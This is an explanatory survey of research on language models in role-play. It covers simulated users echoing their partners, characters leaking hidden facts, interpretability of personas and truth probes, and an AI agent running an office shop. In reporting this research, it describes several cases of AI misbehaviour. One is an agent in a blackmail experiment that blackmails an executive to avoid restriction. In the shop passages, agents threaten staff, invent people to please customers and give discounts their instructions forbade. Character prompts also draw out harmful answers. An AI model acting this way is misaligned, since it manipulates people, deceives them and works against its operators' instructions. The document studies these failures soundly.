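After training, the models that started as assistants acted as users and kept little of the assistant role except some of its style. They let their partner do the answering about as often as the models that started as base models (91% for both at the smaller size, and 95% and 94%, respectively, at the larger), and they kept to their original question slightly more often. But the detector's confidence that a human had written their messages was only 54 to 57%, compared with 79 to 80% for the models that started as base models.

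### Whether better assistants make worse users

Naous and colleagues conclude that better assistants make worse simulators. They base this on two comparisons, one between a small and a larger Llama and one between GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. They write that the larger model does better on one of the six measures in the first pair and two in the second. In their results table, it does better on three in each pair, though sometimes by a tiny margin.

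The claim that better assistants make worse users looks strongest when it comes to staying in the user's role. In both pairs, the larger model answered its own question more often, and GPT-4o did so three times as often as GPT-4o mini. But the larger Llama was much better than the smaller one at keeping to its question, while GPT-4o was worse at this than GPT-4o mini. The two Llamas also come from different releases, so they differ in more than size. Two pairs can show that a better assistant isn't automatically a better user, but they can't establish that improving a model as an assistant makes it worse as a user.

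A newer experiment supports the more modest conclusion. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) judged simulators by the assistants they helped to train. Copies of one small assistant practised with different simulated users, and 283 people then compared the results. The copy that practised with a role-playing model did no better than the original, winning 51% of comparisons, while the copy that practised with a model trained on real users' turns won 58%.

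They also varied the size of the simulator and tested the resulting assistants on tasks from real conversations. Doubling the size of the trained simulator helped, and the resulting assistant won 57% of comparisons against its predecessor. Replacing the role-playing model with newer ones, up to more than twice its size, made no significant difference, so better role-playing ability neither helped nor hurt in this experiment. This is indirect evidence, since an assistant could fail to improve for reasons unrelated to how well the model it practiced with understood the role.

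The trained simulator in that experiment started as an assistant, not a base model. An assistant can therefore learn to be a useful simulated user, though a base model might learn the role more fully. Prompting also helped. When Suh and colleagues opened the simulated conversations with real users' first messages, for example, or told the simulator to be impatient, the resulting assistants improved but still did worse than those produced with the trained simulator.

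*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) notes that trained simulators often match human behaviour better than prompted ones but are harder to adapt to new kinds of user. One method in the Berkeley dissertation tries to avoid this problem by giving a base model a long first-person life story to continue, with no further training. In another, a base model writes the messages and an assistant model supervises.

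### Customers that talk like hotels

In these tests, one side of the conversation was an assistant doing its usual job. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) gave the models on each side different interests. A customer agent might have to book a hotel room within a budget while a hotel agent tried to raise revenue. Each had its own instructions, tools and scoring system, and saw only the other's messages. The researchers paired 22 versions of the customer with three sellers, for a total of 66 configurations, and ran more than 2,500 conversations about hotels, cars and industrial supplies, plus some medical consultations.

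Echoing occurs when an agent abandons its assigned role and speaks or acts as its partner's role would. In one conversation, the hotel confirmed a booking for a Mr Smith. The customer agent, which had just booked the room in that name, then confirmed the booking to Mr Smith again and added, "We look forward to welcoming you to the Business Center Hotel!"

With the three types of sale combined, models echoed in 5 to 70% of conversations. Gemini 2.5 Flash echoed in 64 to 73%, depending on what it was buying, and GPT-5 in 2 to 10%. GPT-4o varied more, from 17% when buying supplies to 58% when buying a car. Models that reasoned before replying echoed 32.8% of the time on average, compared with 37.7% for those that didn't, but additional reasoning made no further difference.

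GPT-4o judged whether each conversation contained echoing. It agreed with human reviewers on 91% of 150 sampled conversations. In another sample, it found echoing in 28% of conversations, while three other models found it in 38 to 46%, so the true rates could be higher.

#### What echoing costs the customer

About 93% of the conversations ended in a deal, so a developer who counted only completed sales would miss the problem. It is less clear how often echoing harms the customer.

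In one car sale, the dealer asked for $35,500 and offered to add a backup camera for another $500. The model playing the customer replied as if it were the salesperson, offering to include the camera and keep the total at $35,000. The dealer accepted, which saved the customer $1,000 on the car and camera.

In a hotel booking, the customer accepted late checkout for an extra $20, which raised the price to $160, and then asked whether it could help the hotel with anything else. The published instructions for hotel customers set a budget of $150, deducted a point for every extra dollar and gave three points for late checkout. If this customer had those instructions, it lost 20 points and gained three by accepting late checkout.

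The first case looks like a failure of style, and the second may also be a failure of goal. Mr Smith's agent had already secured a good price when it began welcoming guests, so the lapse did no harm. Comparing the final scores of customers who echoed with those of customers who didn't, using the same model and seller, would show how far a model also loses the customer's goal when it loses the customer's voice.

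#### An ambiguous job title

The instructions may have caused some of the confusion. The simplest version began "You are a customer agent", which could mean someone who acts for a customer or someone who works in customer service. It described the agent as booking for a human, but also as having "flexibility in pricing and room assignments", even though only a hotel can assign rooms.

A stronger version told the agent that it was booking a room for itself and wasn't responsible for the hotel's success. This reduced echoing in some models but hardly affected Gemini 2.5 Flash. But this version kept the rest of the instructions, including the sentence about pricing and rooms. Shekkizhar and colleagues conclude that prompting can't eliminate echoing. Their experiment supports this for the prompts they tried, but a prompt without that sentence would be a fairer test.

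### Keeping track of who is speaking

Echoing began after about seven or eight turns on average, so the agents might have been forgetting their role. Shekkizhar and colleagues tried to remind them by adding the role description to the agent's own earlier messages every few turns. One agent playing a customer confirmed a reservation as if it were the hotel, then repeated the reminder, "You are a customer agent." The reminder came too late to prevent the lapse, and it repeated the ambiguous title.

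Another remedy worked better. When the researchers required every reply to have two parts, a short statement of the agent's role and the message itself, echoing fell to an average of 9%. That average covers only GPT and Claude Sonnet models because Gemini models had technical trouble with the format. The 32.8% average for reasoning models includes Gemini, which had some of the highest rates, so comparing the two figures overstates the benefit.

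Confusion can also start with the labels in the transcript. Chat software usually marks each message as coming from the user or the assistant, and a model learns to continue the assistant's side. If two models share one transcript with fixed labels, one of them may find its partner's words under the label it treats as its own. Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, tested a simple correction:

1. Store each message with the name of whoever wrote it, for example "client" or "responder".
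2. Before a model replies, make a copy of the conversation for it.
3. In that copy, label the model's own messages "self" and the other speaker's "partner".

Three models took turns as a client with a personal problem to talk about and a responder who chatted as a peer, which made nine pairings. Human reviewers found echoing in 9 to 82% of conversations with a standard shared transcript, depending on the pairing, and in none with separate views.

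An automatic judge still flagged echoing in 3 to 24% of the conversations with separate views. By its count, echoing fell in eight of the nine pairings and rose slightly in the other. The correction clearly helped in most cases, but the reviewers' finding of no echoing holds only if they were more accurate than the judge.

Labels can't fully explain echoing, because the agents in the hotel experiment echoed even though each had a separate history with its own messages in the assistant's position. Luo and Laban suggest two further causes. Post-training may make a model revert to helping, and each slip becomes part of the conversation that both models read, which makes further slips more likely.

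### Copying a partner or returning to service

A customer agent that talks like a hotel agent may be copying its partner, or it may be returning to the service role it practised in post-training. Both explanations predict the same behaviour because a hotel agent is also a service worker. A medical test has the same problem, since a doctor is also a helper. Some patient agents in that test began to interpret their own blood sugar readings and told the doctor that "your diabetes might not be as well-controlled as we'd like".

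Shekkizhar and colleagues favour the training explanation. They point out that customers echoed more than sellers, as we would expect if models drift towards a service role. But they tested 22 versions of the customer and only three sellers, chosen partly because those models rarely echoed. Comparing the same model in both roles would be more informative.

Individual conversations are better evidence that the models return to serving their partner. In a negotiation over batteries, the seller admitted that it had no details of the product. The customer, played by OpenAI's o3, then wrote a complete sales proposal with a price of $3.20 per cell and delivery in 25 days, although it had no such proposal to copy. In *SPASM*, the responder was instructed not to be overly supportive, yet one client told the responder, "I'm here for you." The users in *Flipping the Dialogue* also had no answers to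 copy, since their partner had just said it didn't know.

In other conversations, the model seems to copy its partner. Mr Smith's agent, for example, repeated the hotel's confirmation almost word for word. Perhaps both explanations are right, and a partner's service phrases prompt a model to fall back into the assistant role it was trained for.

An experiment could separate the explanations by giving the model a partner who isn't there to help anyone. For example, the model could play a train passenger who finds someone in their reserved seat, and its partner could play that person.

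| Model's role | Partner's role | If it copies its partner | If it returns to service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel guest | Hotel clerk | Talks like a clerk | Talks like a clerk |
| Hotel clerk | Hotel guest | Asks for a room | Remains a clerk |
| Passenger with the reservation | Passenger in the seat | Argues for staying in the seat | Offers to find the other passenger a better seat |

The same models should play every role, and the partner should follow a script so that one slip can't cause another. Each model should see its own messages labelled as its own, and its instructions should contain no ambiguous titles. Reviewers who don't know the assigned role could then judge who each message sounds like.

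The experiment should also include a model trained on users' turns. When it plays a hotel guest, it can copy the same clerk but has no service role to return to. If it echoes the clerk as often as an assistant model does, copying is the better explanation. If only the assistant model echoes, its training is probably the cause. A mixed result would be harder to interpret, though measuring the models' internal activity might help.

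### Characters who know too much

A model can keep its character's goal and voice and still use facts that the character couldn't know. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) tested this with short scenes. In one, the model plays a character who doesn't speak Spanish and overhears two mechanics talking in Spanish about a mirror hidden in a warehouse. When a companion asks what the mechanics said, the model should answer as someone who didn't understand them, even though it understands Spanish itself.

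A correct answer could be a lucky guess, so every scene had a twin that differed only in the hidden object and place. Zhang counted how often replies mentioned their own scene's fact and subtracted how often they mentioned the twin's:

net use = share naming the scene's own fact − share naming the twin's fact

If 80% of replies named the right object or place and 10% named the twin's, net use would be 70 percentage points.

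Across 11 open-weight models, net use of hidden facts was 67 points for speech in a language the character didn't know and 72 points for speech the character couldn't hear. When Zhang asked the models outside the role-play whether the character understood the foreign speech, ten of the 11 answered correctly for at least 87% of scenes. Net use was still 68 points in the scenes they got right, so misunderstanding the situation was not the main cause. The models also used hidden facts to decide where a character should search, so the leak affected actions as well as conversation.

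Newer and stronger models did much better. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 had net use of at most 1 point in the main tests, and Claude Opus 5.5 at most about 5. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 26 points when the scene only listed the languages the character knew, but more reasoning reduced that to 3. Reasoning didn't help most of the open-weight models with hidden facts. It had also hardly reduced echoing, which is a reason to treat echoing and the use of hidden facts as separate problems.

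Good behaviour could also depend on trivial details. Gemma 4 31B's score rose from 0 to 62 points when Zhang changed only the layout of the scene information, and Qwen3.8 27B's rose from 9 to 68 when only the character description changed. A developer who tested only one layout could wrongly conclude that the model used only what its character knew.

Zhang suggests that the models continue scenes as novelists would, since fiction often tells readers things the characters don't know. Consistent with this, models that wrote the character's line as the scene's author leaked almost as much as models that played the character. The Assistant's habit of answering questions may also contribute. Net use of foreign speech was 82 points when the companion asked what the mechanics had said, and 53 when the companion asked only whether the character had caught it.

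The most reliable remedy was to keep the secret out of the model's input. Zhang replaced each hidden event with what the character could observe, such as somebody putting something away. Net use fell from 61 points to zero across the 11 models, and characters still reported what they were allowed to know. Asking a model to remove the forbidden facts was less reliable, because some models left the secrets in and others removed things the character did know.

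This remedy needs software that records what each character can perceive. It would suit a simulated café, where the program can record that the customer can't see the stockroom. It wouldn't remove what the model learned in training, so a model playing a customer might still show more knowledge of espresso machines than the customer should have.

### Unfamiliar users and characters

A model may also play a role well only with the kinds of people in its training data. In *Understanding Generalization in Role-Playing Models via Information Theory*, Li, Lang and colleagues (2025) trained models to play real people in conversation with English-speaking users. They then changed one part of the situation at a time. The new users had German, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese or Korean backgrounds, the new characters came from fiction and games, and the new dialogues recombined familiar ones or lasted eight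 turns instead of four.

They also proved a limit on how much performance can fall. Their measure of performance compares how closely a model's replies depend on the situation with how closely the reference replies do. The fall is at most

√(2/3) · Ĥ · (√D_user + √D_character + √D_dialogue) + 8Δ^¼

Each D measures how much that part of the situation differs from training, and is zero if nothing has changed. Ĥ reflects how unpredictable the replies are, and Δ reflects how far the model's replies are from the reference replies. Because of the square roots, small changes have a disproportionately large effect. A D of 0.01 adds 0.1 to the sum, while a D of 0.04 adds only 0.2. The researchers acknowledge that the limit is loose.

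The risk was greatest with unfamiliar users, especially Chinese users. This result doesn't separate the effects of language, culture and topic, so it doesn't show that every new user is a problem. For example, a new customer from the same town might cause no trouble.

Reinforcement learning was the only training method that reduced the risk fairly consistently. Adding reasoning written by a stronger model led to worse performance than ordinary fine-tuning, but a method that trained the reasoning and the replies together did better. All of these models still played their assigned character opposite a user. The test therefore measures how well a model maintains a practised role with a new partner, which is easier than taking the partner's place.

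## Measurements inside language models during role-play

When a model playing a hotel guest starts to talk like the clerk, its words alone don't show whether it is copying its partner or going back to being the Assistant. Researchers can also examine the calculations that produce the words. So far they have mostly done this to study how models represent characters, emotions and truth, but they could use the same tools to study echoing.

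### Reading and changing a model's activity

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer it represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which later layers use to predict what comes next. Each list defines a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and many concepts seem to correspond to directions in that space.

A linear probe measures how far a point lies along one direction. To build a probe for truth, researchers run a model on statements they know to be true or false, record the activations *x*, and fit weights *w* and a constant *b* so that

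score = *w*·*x* + *b*

is high for the true statements and low for the false ones. A simpler method subtracts the average activations for one group from the average for the other and uses the difference as the direction.

Unlike these two methods, a sparse autoencoder does not require researchers to decide in advance what to look for. It is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large set of directions, called features, using only a few at a time. Researchers infer what each feature represents from the texts that activate it most.

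A probe shows only that the activations contain some information. In de Haan and colleagues' driving example, the dashboard light predicted braking without causing it, and a probe can similarly detect something the model never uses. Steering tests for a causal effect. Researchers add a multiple α of a direction *v* to the activations while the model runs,

*x* → *x* + α*v*

and see whether its behaviour changes.

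Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, used both methods on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions and used the activations to find a direction for each emotion. They then had the model choose between two activities at a time from a list of 64. It tended to choose activities that activated the "blissful" direction (r = 0.71) and avoid those that activated the "hostile" one (r = −0.74).

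When the researchers added the blissful direction as the model read about an activity, that activity's Elo rating, a score based on wins in paired comparisons, rose by 212 points on average. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had won half its comparisons would now win about 77% of them. Adding the hostile direction lowered ratings by 303 points. These changes suggest that the directions influence the model's preferences, whereas the correlations alone could mean only that the model likes activities that also happen to sound pleasant.

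Strong steering can put a model into a state it would never reach by itself, so the result shows what effect a direction can have, which may not be its normal effect.

### Features the Assistant shares with other characters

Marks and colleagues collect evidence that post-training builds the Assistant mostly from features the base model already has, rather than from new ones. Sparse autoencoders trained on a base model usually still work on the assistant model made from it. Features for sycophancy, secrecy and sarcasm activate on text in which people show those traits, and adding these features to the model's activations makes the Assistant show the same traits.

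In studying emergent misalignment, Wang and colleagues found a "toxic persona" feature that had become more active in misaligned versions of GPT-4o. The feature also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, and steering the model with it strengthens or suppresses the misconduct, depending on the direction. These results are hard to explain if fine-tuning only weakened the model's safety training.

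Some of the characters are not human. For example, features for chatbots such as Alexa are often active when a model talks to users. A few features appear only after post-training (under 1% in one comparison by Minder and colleagues), and these often relate to refusals or questions about the model's emotions. Marks and colleagues warn that reused features may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would make the Assistant look more like other characters than it is.

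Sofroniew and colleagues found another kind of reuse in dialogues between a human and an AI. For example, the direction for the Assistant's anger during its own turn was very similar to the one for the human's anger during the human's turn. A nearly perpendicular direction represented the anger of whoever wasn't speaking. Renaming the speakers "Person 1" and "Person 2" produced much the same directions.

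The model therefore seems to represent emotions as belonging to "the speaker" and "the other one", rather than to the Assistant and the user. That should make a role switch easier, because the same directions apply to either side of the conversation. But the model may not represent a speaker's aims in the same way.

#### Persona vectors

In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method needs only a description of a trait. An automated procedure uses the description to produce two contrasting sets of examples, and the vector is the difference between their average activations. Adding the vector to the model's activations strengthens the trait, and subtracting it suppresses the trait.

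The traits included evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. According to Marks and colleagues, prompts, examples in the conversation and training data all moved models along the same vectors. The "evil" vector could also be broken down into features for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories, which are also active on ordinary text about those subjects. A model told to play a villain and a model made villainous by fine-tuning can therefore score similarly on the "evil" vector, even if they differ in other ways.

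### The Assistant axis

*The Assistant Axis* compares the activations of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B as each model plays 275 roles, answering 240 questions under five prompts for each role. It averages the activations for each role and identifies the main ways in which the averages differ. In all three models, the averages vary most along an axis that runs from characters such as bard and ghost to roles such as reviewer and consultant. The default Assistant is almost at the consultant end.

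The researchers defined the Assistant axis as the Assistant's average activations minus the average for all fully played roles. When they told Qwen that it was an economist and asked where it came from, it normally said that Alibaba had developed it. When they steered it away from the Assistant, it instead said it was born in São Paulo. Steering further often made the models mystical or theatrical.

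The axis already exists in base models. Steering the base versions of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 towards the Assistant made them complete "My job is to" more often with descriptions of supportive professions, such as therapist or consultant. Post-training seems to have used a helpful human type that was already there.

The axis also affects whether a model behaves safely in a role. Prompts that told the models to play characters likely to help with harmful requests produced harmful answers 65 to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5 to 4.5% for the same kinds of request without a character. To reduce this, the researchers stopped the activations from moving too far from the Assistant:

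*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − τ, 0)

Here *h* is the activations, *v* is the axis, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the position along it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If *v* has length 1 and τ is 5, activations at position 2 move up to 5, while activations at 6 don't change. In Qwen and Llama, enforcing this minimum reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without reducing overall performance on four ability tests.

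Ordinary conversation can also move a model along the axis. The models stayed near the Assistant during coding and writing tasks but moved away from it in discussions of users' emotional problems or the model's own nature. The user's latest message predicted the model's position well (R² of 0.53 to 0.77) but predicted the change from its previous position poorly (R² of 0.10). The Assistant therefore seems more like a default that each message can override than a role that the model gradually leaves.

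Distance from the Assistant is a poor guide to what a character wants. An angel and a demon are about equally far from it, but a model playing the demon gives more harmful answers. The axis could still help explain echoing. If a model playing a train passenger moved towards the Assistant just before offering to find its opponent a better seat, that would suggest the model had gone back to trying to serve.

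### What a model represents as true while in character

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tests whether playing a character changes how a model represents facts. It uses 15 historical characters, ten of them real people such as Charles Darwin and five of them general types such as an Athenian chronicler. The main model is Llama 3.3 70B, with Qwen 3 8B as a check.

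For each character, the researchers generated 120 false statements that the character would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Darwin. They compared these with 120 false statements on similar topics that the character would have rejected. If a model only becomes worse at judging old science, both groups should change equally. If it takes on the character's beliefs, the first should move more towards "true".

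The researchers induced the characters in four ways:

- A prompt described the character.
- The conversation began with up to 32 biographical questions and answers that didn't name the character.
- Fine-tuning used 300 answers written in character.
- Open Character Training, a longer process, taught the model a written account of the character's outlook and then trained it on the character's reflections about itself.

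For comparison, the researchers also studied models with emergent misalignment, mostly caused by training on bad medical advice. These models had no historical character, so the tests used other falsehoods, including denials of atrocities.

A truth probe trained on 800 true and 800 false statements measured the internal change, on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true statement scores 1. Two conversational tests measured commitment. In one, the model had apparently just made a false claim, and the user replied that many experts disagreed. In the other, the user asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. The results below are for Llama.

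| Training | Change in truth score | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on answers in character | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The fine-tuned models identified themselves as the character 98% of the time, and prompted models did so every time. Yet a model fine-tuned to play Darwin would usually abandon belief in the aether when challenged, often while still talking like Darwin. The researchers conclude that prompting, biographical examples and ordinary fine-tuning mostly change what a model says.

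These methods did have a small internal effect. Role-play lowered the truth scores of falsehoods, but it lowered them less for falsehoods the character would have believed than for those the character would have rejected. A separate probe distinguished these two groups with 95% accuracy, and its direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction. A model can apparently represent "Darwin would accept this" without representing "this is true", just as a learner can infer someone's goal without adopting it.

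#### How far to trust the truth scores

The scores in the table are not fully comparable. The 0.12 for Open Character Training is the difference between the two groups of falsehoods, while the other two figures are changes within one group. The 0.12 also comes from layer 30, where the researchers found that the truth probe did no better than chance on chat-formatted statements. At layer 56, where the probe worked and where they measured emergent misalignment, the difference was 0.20. Other ways of training and calibrating the probe gave 0.04 and 0.39 at that layer. All three values were positive, so the direction of the difference is more certain than its size.

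The probe may also respond partly to how plausible a statement sounds. On Llama, falsehoods the characters would have believed scored 0.43 after fine-tuning, an increase of only 0.05. They must therefore have scored about 0.38 beforehand, well above the average falsehood.

The conversational tests don't show that the misaligned models had adopted a malicious worldview in particular, because the models defended false claims of every kind, including simple factual errors. The probe results are more specific, because denials of atrocities moved furthest towards "true" while simple errors hardly moved in Llama and Qwen 3. When trained on 7,049 examples each, a misaligned Llama still had a larger truth-score change (0.44) than a Llama trained to be Ada Lovelace (0.17).

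#### Conversations that reverse the scores

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, report much larger changes during role-play. They replayed written conversations to Gemma 3 27B as if it had taken part. In one, an AI discusses its own consciousness, and in another it talks about chakras and ends up calling itself a god. They then gave the model yes-or-no questions, each paired with both possible answers, and used a probe to compare how true each answer appeared.

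The scores reversed for questions on the topic of the conversation, so answers the model had represented as false now looked true. Scores for basic science questions stayed roughly the same. In a scripted argument between two AIs about whether they were conscious, the scores alternated as the model played each side. Science-fiction stories changed the scores much less.

Sturgeon and colleagues placed a statement about the world in the user's turn, while Lampinen and colleagues examined the model's own answer about a subject it had apparently been discussing for several turns. Sturgeon and colleagues got much the same results when they put the statements in the model's turn, so the subject or the long conversation more likely explains the difference in results. One could test this by having a model play Darwin and argue for the aether over many turns, then applying both probes.

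Lampinen and colleagues attribute the reversals to role-play rather than to changed beliefs. The argument between two AIs supports this interpretation, since real beliefs would be unlikely to reverse with every change of speaker. The probe may have been measuring whether a claim was true for the character the model was playing. The experiments suggest that playing a role usually leaves a model's general knowledge intact but can change how it represents the claims its character is making. This makes truth probes risky to use as lie detectors. Steering can be unreliable too, since the same push sometimes had opposite effects at different points in a conversation.

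### Aims beneath the character

These findings describe the characters a model plays, but they leave open whether the model has aims of its own behind the Assistant character. People who think it might often picture the model as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from horror fiction, wearing the Assistant as a mask that it could one day take off. On the opposing view, the model is a neutral simulator. Marks and colleagues compare it to the laws of physics, which have no aims of their own.

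Some evidence supports the first view. Networks have learned superhuman chess and Go through reinforcement learning without human examples, so an agent doesn't need to start as a human-like character. As developers do more post-training, language models could develop aims that don't come from one either. The Assistant's preferences also seem to affect other text in cases besides the coin-toss experiment. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given the start of a list of instructions for making anthrax, with no user or Assistant involved, it always changed the subject.

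The neutral view also has support. When Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats without the usual chat format, it treated the request as part of a computer file and wrote the rest. A model with strong aims of its own might have shown them there, although it might also have had nothing to gain from a file about cats.

An intermediate possibility is a model whose only aims are built into how it chooses a character, like the one that switched between Alice and Bob. If developers rewarded such a model for keeping users engaged, it might learn to switch characters until one held the user's attention, even if none of the characters cared about engagement.

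*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) comes closer to measuring aims. The researchers used a model's choices to estimate how much it favoured different tasks, then trained a probe to predict these estimates from its activations. A probe trained on the Assistant also tracked the change in preferences when the model played an evil character, and steering with it affected every character's choices. Characters with very different tastes therefore seem to share a direction that represents preference. A neutral simulator could use this direction for whichever character it was running, but so could an agent that was playing the characters.

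#### Why a trait is not yet a goal

A feature can influence a model's choices without being a goal. An agent with a goal looks for another way to achieve it when the first one fails, like the customer who gets up and fetches the barista a coffee. Steering experiments usually measure how often a behaviour occurs, not whether the model switches to another method when the first one fails.

In a blackmail experiment by Sofroniew and colleagues, an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 played a company's AI agent, which learned that an executive was about to restrict it and was having an affair. Adding the "desperate" direction or subtracting the "calm" one made blackmail more common. Subtracting calm seems to have made the model more reckless, not more intent on avoiding restriction or better at it. When the researchers subtracted the most calm, the model often told the whole company about the affair,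 which gave up its leverage over the executive. However, such a large change may also have damaged the model's planning.

Goals also last, whereas the emotion directions mostly follow the emotion relevant to the next few words. The researchers trained another probe to find a character's lasting emotional state, and it did well on dialogues like those in its training data. In ordinary documents, though, it responded most to passages with little recognisable emotion. A model can look back at earlier text as needed, so a character's goal might leave no constant trace in the activations, and failing to find such a trace wouldn't prove that the goal was absent.

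A better test would combine steering with an obstacle. Researchers could strengthen a feature for helpfulness in a model playing a café customer, have the barista decline the customer's help, and see whether the model found another way to help her. If it did so in several situations, it would be reasonable to call the feature part of a goal. Researchers would still need to find out whether the goal belonged to the customer, the Assistant or the model playing them both.

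## A language model running a real shop

Running a shop tests an agent's goal for longer than a conversation does, because customers, suppliers and the agent's own mistakes can interfere with that goal for weeks. In 2025 Anthropic, which develops Claude, and Andon Labs, which evaluates AI safety, let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The model had been trained to play the Assistant, and its training data probably included a great deal about shopkeepers, but nobody had trained it to be one.

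An assistant and a shopkeeper both give people what they ask for. But an assistant has usually succeeded if the person leaves satisfied, while a shopkeeper also has to charge enough to stay in business. A model that kept the Assistant's goal could look like a good shopkeeper until a customer asked for a discount the shop couldn't afford.

### A month in the office shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase, which lasted about a month. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. Its instructions said that it owned a vending machine, that its task was to make a profit by stocking popular products, and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The shop was really a small fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack, the office messaging system. It also kept notes, because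 the shop's full history was too long to read at once. Andon Labs' staff restocked the fridge and, without telling Claudius, acted as its wholesaler.

Claudius did some of the job well. It quickly found suppliers of a Dutch chocolate milk, started taking pre-orders when an employee suggested it, and refused requests for harmful things. But it lost money. It handed out discount codes, lowered prices it had already quoted, and gave away goods, from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. Its net worth fell most after it bought a lot of metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. When an employee asked why staff got 25% off if nearly all the customers were staff, Claudius agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

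Claudius also made mistakes that had nothing to do with generosity. Someone offered $100 for six cans of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which cost $15 online, and Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. For a while it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. It also kept charging $3 for Coke Zero after a customer pointed out that the staff fridge next to the shop had it for free.

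### The shopkeeper in a blazer

On 31 March, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with an Andon Labs employee named Sarah, who did not exist. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find someone else to do the restocking. Overnight it claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the home of the cartoon family the Simpsons. The next morning it promised to deliver orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

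Staff objected that a language model can't wear clothes, and Claudius tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It then noticed that it was April Fool's Day, and its notes recorded an imaginary meeting in which security told it that someone had modified it, as a joke, to believe it was human. It repeated this explanation to staff and went back to work.

Anthropic doesn't know what set the episode off. Claudius behaved more like a learner that had taken on a whole person's identity than like an excessively helpful assistant, since it was threatening the company it depended on, and assistant models normally say that they are AI. Almost every shop owner in its training text must have been human, with a body and clothes. o3's claim to have its own laptop was a similar mistake. The instructions may also have contributed, since they told Claudius that it was a digital agent but also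 gave it a "home office". Claudius never confused its side of the sale with the customer's, unlike the customer agents that echoed their sellers.

### Cost records, checklists and a manager

The second phase, which Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes, used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic and Andon Labs changed a good deal else at the same time:

- Claudius could always see what it had paid for each item in stock.
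- It got customer records, a browser for comparing suppliers, and a way to collect payment before ordering.
- Before answering a request for a new product, it had to check the price and delivery time.
- A second agent took over custom T-shirts and other branded goods.
- A third agent, called Seymour Cash, became its manager, with sales targets to set and financial decisions to approve.

The shop began to make money, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. It grew to two machines in San Francisco and one each in New York and London. Revenue was still small. In one message the manager reported $2,649.20 against a target of $15,000 for the quarter, and miscalculated the remaining gap by about $64.

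After the manager arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of items given away halved. The manager refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to be lenient with a customer, but it approved about eight times as many, or roughly 89% of the total. Refunds also tripled and store credits doubled. Refunding one item in full loses as much revenue as selling five at 20% off. Some of those refunds were surely owed, and if the shop was selling more, part of the increase was ordinary growth. Even so, Anthropic thinks the shop may have become profitable in spite of its manager.

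Cash and Claudius ran on the same underlying model, and some nights they exchanged messages for hours about "eternal transcendence". Refusing a request should have been easier for Cash, because it only had to disappoint Claudius and not a customer, but it usually said yes. If these agents were trying to please someone, it may have been whoever was asking at the time.

### Whether helpfulness caused the losses

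After both phases, Anthropic suspected that training Claude to be helpful had made it too willing to give customers what they asked for. Andon Labs had reached the same view from a wider range of models. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven vending machines that six models ran in the offices of several companies, with more than 500 users and over $14,000 in sales. None of the agents made a meaningful profit, and they often gave discounts that their instructions forbade. In nearly all the deception that Andon Labs found, an agent invented something to please a customer, such as a pricing team of four people with made-up names.

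In the most extreme case, an agent held a $1 happy hour and agreed to include a Tesla Cybertruck. It estimated that it had taken $40 for goods that would cost about $493,000. It then asked Andon Labs for guidance and cancelled the orders. An assistant's eagerness to help might explain giving away a bag of crisps, but agreeing to sell a car for $1 also takes very poor judgment.

The two explanations for Claudius's losses fit different parts of the record.

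| What Claudius did | If it wanted to please whoever was asking | If it lacked information or a routine |
|---|---|---|
| Gave discounts and free goods on request | Expected | Possible, if it didn't know what they cost |
| Sold metal cubes below cost | Expected, if customers wanted low prices | Expected, since it quoted prices without research |
| Passed up $100 for drinks that cost $15 | Not expected | Expected, if it didn't check the price |
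| Sent payments to an account that didn't exist | Not expected | Expected |
| Brought back discounts days after ending them | Expected | Expected, if it forgot its decision |

The Irn-Bru episode is the hardest to explain by helpfulness. Selling the drinks would have pleased the customer and made a profit of up to $85, so an agent that wanted to please people had good reason to order them. Claudius may instead have kept an assistant's habits without its goal. In a chat, it is often enough to respond to a suggestion with a friendly acknowledgement, but a shopkeeper has to buy the drinks. If so, the behavior would still be carried over from post-training, but rewarding the model for being less generous would not fix it.

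The second phase gives the other explanation some support, because the shop improved although nobody had trained a model to be a shopkeeper. That explanation is most convincing for sales below cost, which are easier to avoid when the cost is on the screen. But a remedy can work without removing the cause. A café worker who loves giving cake away will give away less if each free slice requires a form, even though she still loves doing it. Andon Labs also found that reminding an agent of its profit goal helped to balance its priorities. The agents evidently understood that they were supposed to make money, but constant requests kept distracting them.

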